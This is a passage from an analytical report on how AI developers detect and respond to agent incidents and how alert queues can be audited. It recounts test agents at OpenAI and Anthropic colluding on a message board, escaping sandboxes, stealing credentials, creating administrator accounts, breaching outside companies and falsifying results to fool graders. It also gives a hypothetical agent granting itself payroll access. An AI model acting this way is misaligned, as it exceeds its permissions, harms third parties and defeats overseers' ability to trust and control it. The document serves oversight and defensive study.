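On 5 July the response was much stronger. The team took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt store online at 01:16 the next day, without the shared credential or the vulnerable functions that the agents had used. OpenAI also reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes the software. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents used a separate weakness to reach the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online.

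OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. But its own responders had identified the message board on 27 June. If the 5 July case file had included those findings, the leaders would have known that the agents were cooperating, and might have kept the tests off until somebody understood how.

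### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI received another alert, about unusual use of internal accounts, at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes later. OpenAI does not say when a person first opened the alert, so the delay could have come from the alert waiting to be opened, the investigation or the decision to stop the tests.

The agents kept working during those hours. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. A pause within half an hour of the alert would have come before both events.

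Stopping the tests did not remove the administrator accounts that agents had created or shut down every version of the models involved. Agents had created one of these accounts at 16:48, and responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 such accounts. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models responsible for most of the attack, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still in light use. A company needs a reliable list of where a model's versions are running to withdraw it completely.

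### How Hugging Face found out

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the intrusion on 20 July, nine days after agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's servers. By then, Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion, cut off access and publicly announced the breach. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials they had found among the agents' files, and Hugging Face replied that it already had.

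OpenAI was slow to notify Hugging Face, but it doesn't seem to have held the news back. Its responders contacted Hugging Face the same day they found the credentials, and the company published a notice on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). For most of the nine days, nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to report, so a stricter deadline for notifying victims would have changed almost nothing if it ran from when the company became aware.

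The agents also used an account at a storage company that OpenAI calls Organization 1 and broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI describes working with affected third parties but gives no date for notifying the owners of the account or the application.

### Missing and unreliable records

Most of this response timeline has no independent confirmation. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their investigation did not cover the events in May, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, or OpenAI's detection, response and planned reforms. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and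 did not check its claims. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, but that work was part of OpenAI's own investigation.

Within their scope, the investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had unusually good access. They read a copy of the message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 agent transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The records still had several faults:

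- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the available time and computing power. The investigators estimated the times themselves and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the test machines had reset. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July.
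- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the systems that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but cannot rule it out.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained results that agents had deliberately falsified.

The falsified results the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. The agents tried to fool the program they believed would score their tests, and showed little sign of trying to fool people. But more skilful falsifications would be harder to spot, and Wijk and colleagues accept that they may have missed some.

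OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but the investigators found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both accounts could be true if an agent made a tool return a false result and the log accurately recorded what the tool returned. A reviewer would still be reading a false result.

The volume of records caused another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was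 reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

The investigation improved considerably with more data. The investigators had about 285 transcripts for their first two visits and a set of 1,196 for the third, and they revised and expanded their report after each return visit. A company that has to act within an hour can't wait for a third version, which is a good reason to have complete, timestamped logs ready before an incident.

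### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three such breaches on 30 July. The tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. They involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

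The disclosure was incomplete because Anthropic had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It did not find them until August, when it was gathering material to share with METR. The transcripts showed a fourth incident, which had occurred about seven months earlier, in January 2026, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected by the incidents.

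Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. People would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read them at ten minutes each. The search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it worked, although finding known incidents is an easier test than finding unknown ones.

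As far as the public record shows, there was no alert queue in these cases. Anthropic had recorded the evidence, but nobody was checking whether the supposedly simulated attacks targeted real organisations. A simple automatic check for connections to public internet addresses during each test would probably have raised an alert while somebody could still stop the agent. The later search used much the same signal.

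A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raises the problem of divided responsibility. According to ai.rud.is, AISI ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, with internet access and without the models' normal safeguards. Agents acted against real targets in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report on 14 August. AISI held the records, but Anthropic, as the developer, knew Mythos 5 best, a split much like the one between the vendor and customer in the earlier example.

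### Two more failures at Anthropic

In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start subagents without permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the subagents, and according to ai.rud.is, people found out only because of the deletion.

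Anthropic believes that the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but without a monitoring record, investigators can't confirm this or rule out something worse than a mistake. The missing monitor also prevented an early alert.

The second case involved people rather than agents, but it clearly shows the difference between detection and response. In April, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. They had access for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. An instant response would have shortened the exposure by less than 1%.

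Anthropic had kept transcripts of the contractor chats without bioweapon classifiers, described at the start, and could search them afterwards. The Next Web reports that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Only 62 of the flagged transcripts did not come from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output), and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in those. The transcripts let the company estimate the damage, though they couldn't replace the missing alerts.

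### Which part failed?

Five kinds of failure cover most of these cases: no monitoring, no alert, late review, unclear ownership and slow notification. The response to the 27 June alert was a sixth kind, a wrong decision, because people received the alert, investigated it and understood much of what was happening.

| Case | How it came to light | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | An internal team noticed it | Probably unclear ownership |
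| OpenAI, 27 June | A security alert | Wrong decision |
| OpenAI, 5 July | The package store failed | No early alert, then a premature restart |
| OpenAI, 8–13 July | Hugging Face discovered the intrusion | No monitoring of the agents' reasoning |
| OpenAI, 19 July | A security alert | Late containment, perhaps from late review |
| Anthropic, tests from January onwards | Searches of old transcripts, at least for the fourth incident | No alert |
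| Anthropic, deleted jobs | The damage itself | No monitoring |
| Anthropic, contractor chats | A later discovery that flags had not been recorded | No alert |

Slow notification doesn't appear as a main failure because in the Hugging Face case it resulted from the lack of detection. Late review may be underrepresented because companies rarely publish when a person opened an alert.

The table covers only incidents that someone found and a company chose to disclose. An alert that a reviewer handled quickly and correctly is much less likely to become public. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often queues fail, but they show that a failure can happen at almost any stage.

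### Would a better queue have prevented the breach?

OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning did not run on these tests, so they produced no alerts between 8 and 13 July, and more reviewers would not have helped. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have detected the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. If so, and if the team had followed the new 30-minute rule, it would have paused the tests before agents found and shared 14 Hugging Face users' credentials at 09:41 on 10 July.

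That claim deserves some caution. OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying this incident, so the monitor had an advantage it would not have had in early July. "More than a day" may also be too late for the other victims, since agents were already running commands in the Modal customer's application at 08:30 on 9 July. And a page only helps if the people who receive it decide to stop the test, which the on-call staff had declined to do on 27 June.

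It was reasonable for OpenAI to run the tests without some safeguards, because it wanted to measure what its models could do and a classifier that blocks hacking would have distorted the results. But a monitor that only raises alerts doesn't affect the results unless somebody acts on one, so the need to switch off blocking was a poor reason to leave the agents' reasoning unmonitored.

Stopping the test on 27 June would probably not have been enough by itself. The breach came from new test runs that began on 7 July, and the agents used a different weakness from the one that OpenAI fixed on 5 and 6 July. A pause might have helped if it had lasted until somebody had explained the message board and checked for other routes out. The agents' administrator accounts had existed since the evening of 26 June, so a thorough investigation could have found the takeover about a week before the store failed.

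IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings and the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. That reading fits the events in May and June well, but it fits the July breach less well because there was no alert to respond to at the time. OpenAI needed both to make better decisions about the alerts it had and to improve its monitoring so that it would produce the alerts it lacked.

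An early alert would also have been much easier to handle. Wijk and colleagues report that more than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July, and that about 1,200 eventually did. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing one alert from each of the 1,200 agents would take 200 hours. The queue would have needed to group the alerts by cause, and one person would have needed the authority to stop every run of the test at once.

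### What the companies changed

OpenAI's most visible response was to pause reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it had paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for work that could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. Reviewing work before it resumes is closer to the restart rule in the previous section than what happened on 7 July.

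OpenAI now requires its expanded monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. From 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of its then-unreleased Astra model with tools, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A company under commercial pressure may be tempted to reduce this substantial recurring cost by monitoring only a sample of that activity.

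The planned changes to incident response address the earlier mistakes more directly. OpenAI is developing severity levels that would require escalation for certain behaviours, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to bypass a boundary. Under such a rule, the team that noticed the message board in May would have had to report it, and the on-call staff in June could not have settled the matter alone. OpenAI also plans to name the teams that must take part in each response and is building a tool to stop tests across the company by type of work, agent or task.

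Under the 30-minute rule, reviewers must pause unless they can show that an alert is a false positive, so much depends on how they interpret that term. The responders on 27 June knew that the scanning was real, but the on-call staff apparently considered it acceptable in a hacking test. A reviewer who thinks the same way could label a similar alert a false positive and let the test continue. OpenAI could prevent this by defining a false positive as an alert about an event that did not happen or that somebody had explicitly approved, and by sending any other reason for continuing to a second person.

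Anthropic's new blocking controls would very likely have prevented the subagents from skipping permission checks, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has also patched some of the weaknesses that a METR staff member found during three weeks of testing its monitoring in February and March. It is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks that become visible only across many requests. That would help with searches like the one it ran in August, but 30 days of data would have gone nowhere near far enough back to find an incident from January. After these changes, Anthropic's monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive clusters, so another agent could delete jobs there without raising an alert.

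## How can an organisation tell whether its alert queue works?

Several of the weaknesses at OpenAI and Anthropic became known only after an agent had done damage. A company can look for such weaknesses earlier by tracing each alert in a sample of past alerts from the agent's action to closure. This might take an hour per alert, but unlike a count of closed alerts, it shows whether the response worked.

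### Following an alert from the event to closure

The tester should not report to the manager who runs the queue. The tester should draw the sample from the monitor's own output, because a sample from the ticketing system would leave out any alert that was lost before it reached a person. For each alert, the tester finds the raw event in an independent log. For the 02:10 export, the database's audit log records when the transfer began and which account started it.

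| Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| When did the monitor raise the alert? | The monitor's log and the ticket agree, and the file gives the time of the agent's action | The ticket has only the time somebody opened it |
| Who owned it? | A named person acknowledged it within the limit for its severity, or the software escalated it | The owner was a team or a mailbox, or the limit passed and nothing happened |
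| Did each handover work? | Every new owner accepted the alert by name | The alert had no owner for some period |
| What evidence did the reviewer see? | Access logs show that the reviewer opened the decisive records before deciding | The reviewer opened only a summary, or opened the records afterwards |
| Why did the reviewer reach this verdict? | The written reason follows from the evidence | The ticket has only "false positive" |
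| What action followed? | The affected system's own log confirms it | Only the ticket mentions it |
| Did the action work? | The agent fails when the tester tries to repeat the disputed act from its account | Nobody tested this, or the attempt succeeds |

An alert must meet every line to pass. For a false alarm that needed no action, the tester skips the last two lines but checks that nobody has left the agent suspended by mistake. If records are missing, the alert fails, because the company cannot show that its response worked. The tester should write down which line failed, because the fix depends on it. Better record-keeping, for example, won't help a reviewer who misreads the evidence.

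Because the time limits themselves may be too generous, the tester should also note how much harm had occurred by the time of containment.

### A closed alert whose agent kept its access

Suppose that at 14:04 on 3 March, a monitor flags an agent that prepares software releases. The agent has added its own account to a group that can read payroll data. An analyst acknowledges the alert at 14:10 and finds that the agent misread an instruction to check who had access. The analyst removes the account from the group at 14:41 and closes the alert at 14:52, attaching a screenshot of the group without the agent in it.

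A tester picks this alert at random on 24 March. It had a named owner, a quick response, a sensible verdict and a confirmed action. The tester then uses the agent's account to request a dummy payroll record, and the database returns it.

The cause is a job that rebuilds the group from a configuration file at 02:00 every night. The agent had edited that file as well, so it regained its access about eleven hours after the analyst removed it and has held it for almost three weeks. The screenshot accurately showed the group's membership when the analyst took it, but the company needed to know whether the agent could still read payroll data the next day.

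The tester reopens the alert, and an engineer corrects the file. Somebody then has to check the payroll database's log to see whether the agent used its access during those weeks. The company should also recheck every alert that analysts closed by removing an account from a group, because the nightly job may have reversed those fixes too. When a fix changes permissions, analysts should close the alert only after the fix passes a second test following the next configuration run.

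An AI model's report of success needs the same kind of check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a model that submitted work in every trial on a set of coding tasks, but an external check found that it had solved only 44%. If an AI model repairs permissions and then closes the alert itself, a separate program should test the repair.

### Which alerts and activity to sample

A company that samples only the alerts its reviewers closed will learn about only one part of the queue.

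| Sample | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that people closed | Wrong verdicts, missing reasons and fixes that failed | Alerts that nobody closed, and harm that raised no alert |
| Alerts that software dismissed | True alerts that a filter or an AI reviewer discarded | Harm that raised no alert |
| Overdue alerts | Missing owners and broken escalation | The quality of finished reviews |
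| Activity that raised no alert | Harm that the monitor missed | Rare harm, unless the sample is enormous |

Rechecking closed alerts cannot find harm that the monitor missed, because that harm never entered the queue. In the example of a million runs a day, ten runs are harmful and the monitor flags eight. The company could recheck every closed alert without making a mistake and still not find the other two.

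Randomly sampling the unflagged runs would hardly help. With two harmful runs among almost a million, testers would have to read about 1.5 million runs, drawn over several days, for a 95% chance of finding even one harmful run. At ten minutes each, that would take 250,000 hours. If the company knew that both missed runs were among the 10,000 a day that can send data outside, testers would have to read about 15,000 runs, which would take 2,500 hours. That is still too much for people, although software could do a first pass.

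A small sample of unflagged activity is still worth reading, mainly to find kinds of harm that nobody thought to monitor. The tester should draw the sample from account or billing records, because the monitor's records leave out any agent that the monitor doesn't cover. Whenever the company learns of a harm through something other than an alert, such as a customer's complaint, it should also find out whether an alert existed and what happened to it.

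Alerts that software dismissed are easier to check. Boston and colleagues call for periodically sampling the "marginal" findings that their severity rules do not send to people. But in their experiment, a single repeated fault produced 98.5% of those findings, so a random sample of 59 would have had about a 41% chance of containing only findings from that fault. Testers should therefore group dismissed alerts by cause and sample from each group.

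Overdue alerts are usually few enough for a tester to check one by one, asking who should have answered each alert and whether the automatic suspension worked. If there are too many to check, the company already knows it needs more reviewers or fewer alerts.

### How many alerts to check

Suppose a tester randomly samples n alerts from a very large set of closed alerts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 5% and a sample of 59, this is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. A sample of 59 with no failures would therefore be unlikely if the rate were 5% or more, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. To say the same for 1%, it needs a sample of 299 with no failures, because 0.99^299 is also just under 5%.

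| Failure rate to rule out | Sample size if no alert fails | Sample size if one alert fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

At an hour per alert, 59 cases take one person about a week and a half, and 299 take about seven and a half weeks. Most companies can spare the time to test 59 alerts a quarter. One failure among the 59 isn't a disaster, but the company can then claim only that its failure rate is below about 8%.

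The company has to set the sample size before it starts. If it draws 59 alerts, finds a failure, and draws another 59 in the hope of finding none, a queue with a 5% failure rate has almost a 10% chance of passing instead of 4.8%. The alerts also need to be independent. If 40 of the 59 came from one faulty update and the same analyst closed them together, the company has effectively checked little more than 20 decisions.

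The arithmetic also assumes that the tester notices every failure. A tester who notices only half of them can have 59 cases that look clean when the true failure rate is close to 10%. This is a good reason for the tester to try the agent's permission directly, as in the payroll case, instead of relying on a plausible ticket.

### Sampling rare, severe alerts

A random sample of alerts mostly contains common types, which are rarely the most dangerous. The company with 1,008 alerts a day receives 90,720 in a 90-day quarter. If 90 of them are critical, a random sample of 299 has about a 74% chance of containing no critical alerts.

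Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the alerts into groups and sampling each group separately. The company might check every critical alert, 100 of the high-severity ones, and 150 of the rest.

| Severity | Alerts in the quarter | Alerts checked | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 90 | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| High | 900 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Medium and low | 89,730 | 150 | 3 | 2% |

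The testers found 17 failures in 340 alerts, or 5%, but that overstates the rate for the whole queue because critical alerts are heavily overrepresented in the sample. Weighting each stratum by its true size gives an estimate of about 2%, though the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Neither overall rate should reassure the company, because one in ten responses to critical alerts failed. That 10% is exact for the quarter, since the testers checked every critical alert. The company should report the strata separately and use the overall rate only to compare quarters.

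*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives a similar example for testing the graders that judge an agent's work. If 2% of items have defects, a sample of 100 contains about two defective items, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. If the sample contains 40 defective items, missing one changes the rate by 2.5 points.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another reviewer judges an alert from the same case file without seeing the first verdict. This measures how consistently people judge alerts. The sample should include both alerts that the first reviewer closed as harmless and alerts that led to action. If every alert in the sample was closed as harmless, the second reviewer can guess the first verdict.

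High agreement can be misleading when most alerts are harmless. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 alerts. They both call 85 harmless and five harmful, and disagree about ten. They agree 90% of the time, but two people who each call 90% of alerts harmless would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

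A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* uses the same figures to warn about automatic graders, and adds that two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time but have an undefined kappa. The same would be true of two tired reviewers who dismiss every alert.

Agreement also doesn't prove that either reviewer is right, since both may make the same mistake if the case file lacks the approval record. If they disagree, a third person with access to more evidence has to settle it. A second reviewer who works in the afternoon with no deadline can judge what the file supports, but that doesn't establish what a deputy could reasonably have decided in three minutes at 02:15.

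### Planted test alerts

A company can also plant cases whose answers it already knows. A fake alert placed directly in the queue tests the reviewers. Staged activity, such as an agent exporting invented customer records to an address the company secretly owns, tests the monitor and the filters as well. Charnock and colleagues recommend testing coverage, accuracy and escalation together, because some weaknesses arise from how two systems interact. For example, a monitor might flag the export correctly, but a filter written for an older version of the monitor might discard the flag.

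*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that build the most capable models, describes a more demanding test. Developers deliberately train a model to pursue sabotage or deception, then test whether their full set of monitors and controls detects it. Few other companies could do this, but most could stage an export.

Measuring recall with planted activity takes much less work than reading unflagged runs. If the monitor and the reviewers together catch 59 staged exports out of 59, the company can be 95% confident that they would catch more than 95% of exports like these. Smaller tests leave a lot of doubt. With 18 caught out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 68% to 99%.

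The main weakness of the method is that its results apply only to alerts like the planted ones. People plant the kinds of harm they have already thought of, and their staged exports may be more obvious than a real one. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the invented data. Planting eight true alerts a day in the example would double the share of true alerts from 0.8% to 1.6%, which might make reviewers more attentive than usual.

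Live tests can also cause false alarms and disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tag an evaluator's traffic so that they can filter out the alerts it triggers. When the test is of the reviewers, they shouldn't be able to see the tag. The monitor shouldn't skip tagged traffic either, because a real agent with the same tag would then go unmonitored. It is better for one coordinator to keep a private list of the planted cases and call off the response before a reviewer suspends something important.

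### Unannounced exercises at night

A stand-down drill tests whether a shutdown works. To find out whether anybody would order one, an organisation can run an unannounced exercise at 02:10 on a Sunday. The exercise shows how long the person on duty takes to answer, whether the deputy's phone number is right, and whether the deputy's account can suspend an agent. It can also show whether the deputy feels free to act.

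An exercise can make the queue look more effective than it would be in a real incident. An analyst who suspects an exercise may suspend the agent at once, knowing that a mistake will do no harm. The organisers may also choose a quiet night with full staffing to avoid endangering real work. They should include some holidays and busy nights, and put a second team on standby for real alerts.

Exercises can also do harm. If staff come to assume that strange alerts at night are tests, they may respond slowly to a real one. Staff should treat every alert as real until the coordinator says otherwise. A reviewer who handles an exercise badly should get help rather than a reprimand.

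### When targets reward hasty dismissal

Mean time to close is easy to calculate but a poor target, because it can improve when a reviewer misses a real problem. Suppose a reviewer closes 99 false alerts in eight minutes each and spends six hours on a real leak, including a check that the fix worked. The mean is about 11.5 minutes. If the reviewer had dismissed the leak after eight minutes too, the mean would have been eight minutes, or about 30% lower.

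The same target rewards a team for neglecting old alerts, because open alerts don't count towards the mean. A team that closes ten alerts from last month will look slower than one that leaves them open.

A company can reduce these distortions by pairing each measure with another that gets worse when people cut corners.

| Measure | How people can improve it without reducing risk | Measure to pair with it |
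|---|---|---|
| Mean time to close | Dismiss alerts quickly, or leave difficult ones open | Share of closures that blind review overturns, and the age of open alerts |
| Share acknowledged on time | Acknowledge alerts and then do nothing | Share of true alerts contained before the harm became serious |
| Alerts handled per shift | Read only the summaries | Share of planted alerts caught |
| Monitor's precision | Flag only the obvious cases | Recall on planted activity |
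| Monitor's recall | Flag nearly everything | Number of alerts per reviewer |
| Share of alerts reopened | Discourage people from reopening them | Share of sampled fixes that still work |

Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report both the share of known bad behaviour that an AI monitor flags and how often it raises false alarms.

Pairing two measures works only if the people under pressure to improve one don't produce the other. The queue's manager can report closing times, but somebody else should run the blind reviews and the planted tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a substitute measure can keep rising after the quality it stands for has peaked, and advises watching the relationship between the two. If closing times fall for three months while blind reviewers overturn more and more closures, the extra speed probably comes from hasty dismissals.

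If blind reviewers recheck 100 closures a month, an increase from two overturned verdicts to five could easily be due to chance. The company would need several months of similar results, or a much larger sample, to show that review had become worse.

### Internal audit and outside assessment

An internal auditor knows the company's systems, can read sensitive files and can repeat the tests every month at little cost. But the company pays the auditor, who also picks up many of its assumptions. If everybody at the company believes that alerts from hacking tests are normal, as OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have done in June, the auditor may believe it too.

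An outside assessor is more likely to question such a belief, but depends on the company for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months, interview staff, and read escalation logs and decision records to compare what people do with the policy.

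An audit at the second level would cover much of the test sheet above. According to Brundage and colleagues, it can uncover sloppy practice in the areas the auditors examine, but not problems in systems they didn't sample. The auditors also have to assume that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't deceiving them. A company could satisfy them by showing them its best-run queue. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake "portfolio blindness".

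The auditor should therefore choose the alerts from a complete list of the company's queues. Brundage and colleagues include random sampling of logs and protected channels for whistleblowers among the safeguards against selective disclosure that the highest levels need. Random sampling takes little enough work to use at every level. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

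Cost limits how often outsiders can do this. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the second. Those figures are for leading AI developers, and a company with a single maintenance agent needs a far smaller audit. It could have its internal auditor test 59 alerts a quarter and pay an outside firm once a year to repeat a random sample of those tests, which would check the auditor's work as well as the queue.

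Results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For an alert queue, a new filter, a different model behind the monitor or a smaller night shift would each be a reason to test again.

#### Reports to regulators

California, New York and, less clearly, the EU require developers of the most capable models to report on the risks of using those models internally. Delaney and colleagues set out what such a report should contain. Their list for monitoring covers what the monitors look for, how often they run and who reviews their output. It omits how quickly people respond to alerts and whether anyone checks that a fix worked, although it does include what developers did to remedy security incidents.

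This omission matters because developers who follow the guide must explain leaving out an item only if it is on the list. A developer could therefore report excellent monitors without mentioning that nobody reads the alert queue in time. It would help to add the share of critical alerts contained on time and the share of sampled closures that passed a test like the one above.

#### Evaluators inside the company

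Charnock and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation GovAI, propose giving outside evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Part of the evaluators' job would be to find out whether flags reach the right reviewers quickly enough to prevent harm. They would examine three kinds of evidence:

- the escalation rules and the queues, to see which flags reach reviewers and how long this takes
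- the filters, to count the flags that software discards before anyone sees them
- past incident logs, to judge whether people handled earlier flags in time

For flags raised during a model's training, the evaluators would also check whether a person sees them early enough to affect the training run. Late review can be especially harmful at this stage because the model may already have learned the flagged behaviour.

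METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic, the first assessment of this kind, covered most of what Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to test about a monitor's coverage and accuracy. But they note that METR's published account doesn't mention testing escalation and review. Although METR may have looked at that stage without writing about it, there seems to be no public result from an outside test of it at Anthropic. Anthropic has acknowledged doing little evaluation of its summaries and human review.

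The pilot showed that a developer can respond quickly to an outsider's finding. METR discovered that a bug had left subagents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. METR's report describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had declined to fix it. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to report to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and to take serious or unresolved problems to the board. They would later add a government body for cases in which the board fails to act.

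They also recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because monitoring systems change too quickly for occasional visits to keep up. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised ongoing access. A long stay lets evaluators check whether a fix still works weeks later. In the payroll example, the alert had been correctly closed by the afternoon of 3 March, but an evaluator who was still there the next morning could have found that the agent had its access back.

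Long stays may also make evaluators less critical of people they work beside every day. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues from outside the developer's offices periodically review the findings. Unannounced checks would show how the queue runs when nobody has prepared for a visit, but developers may resist them because they require staff and secure access at short notice. A small unannounced check of an alert queue would be fairly easy to arrange. The evaluator could choose a few alerts from the previous night and ask to follow them to closure that morning.
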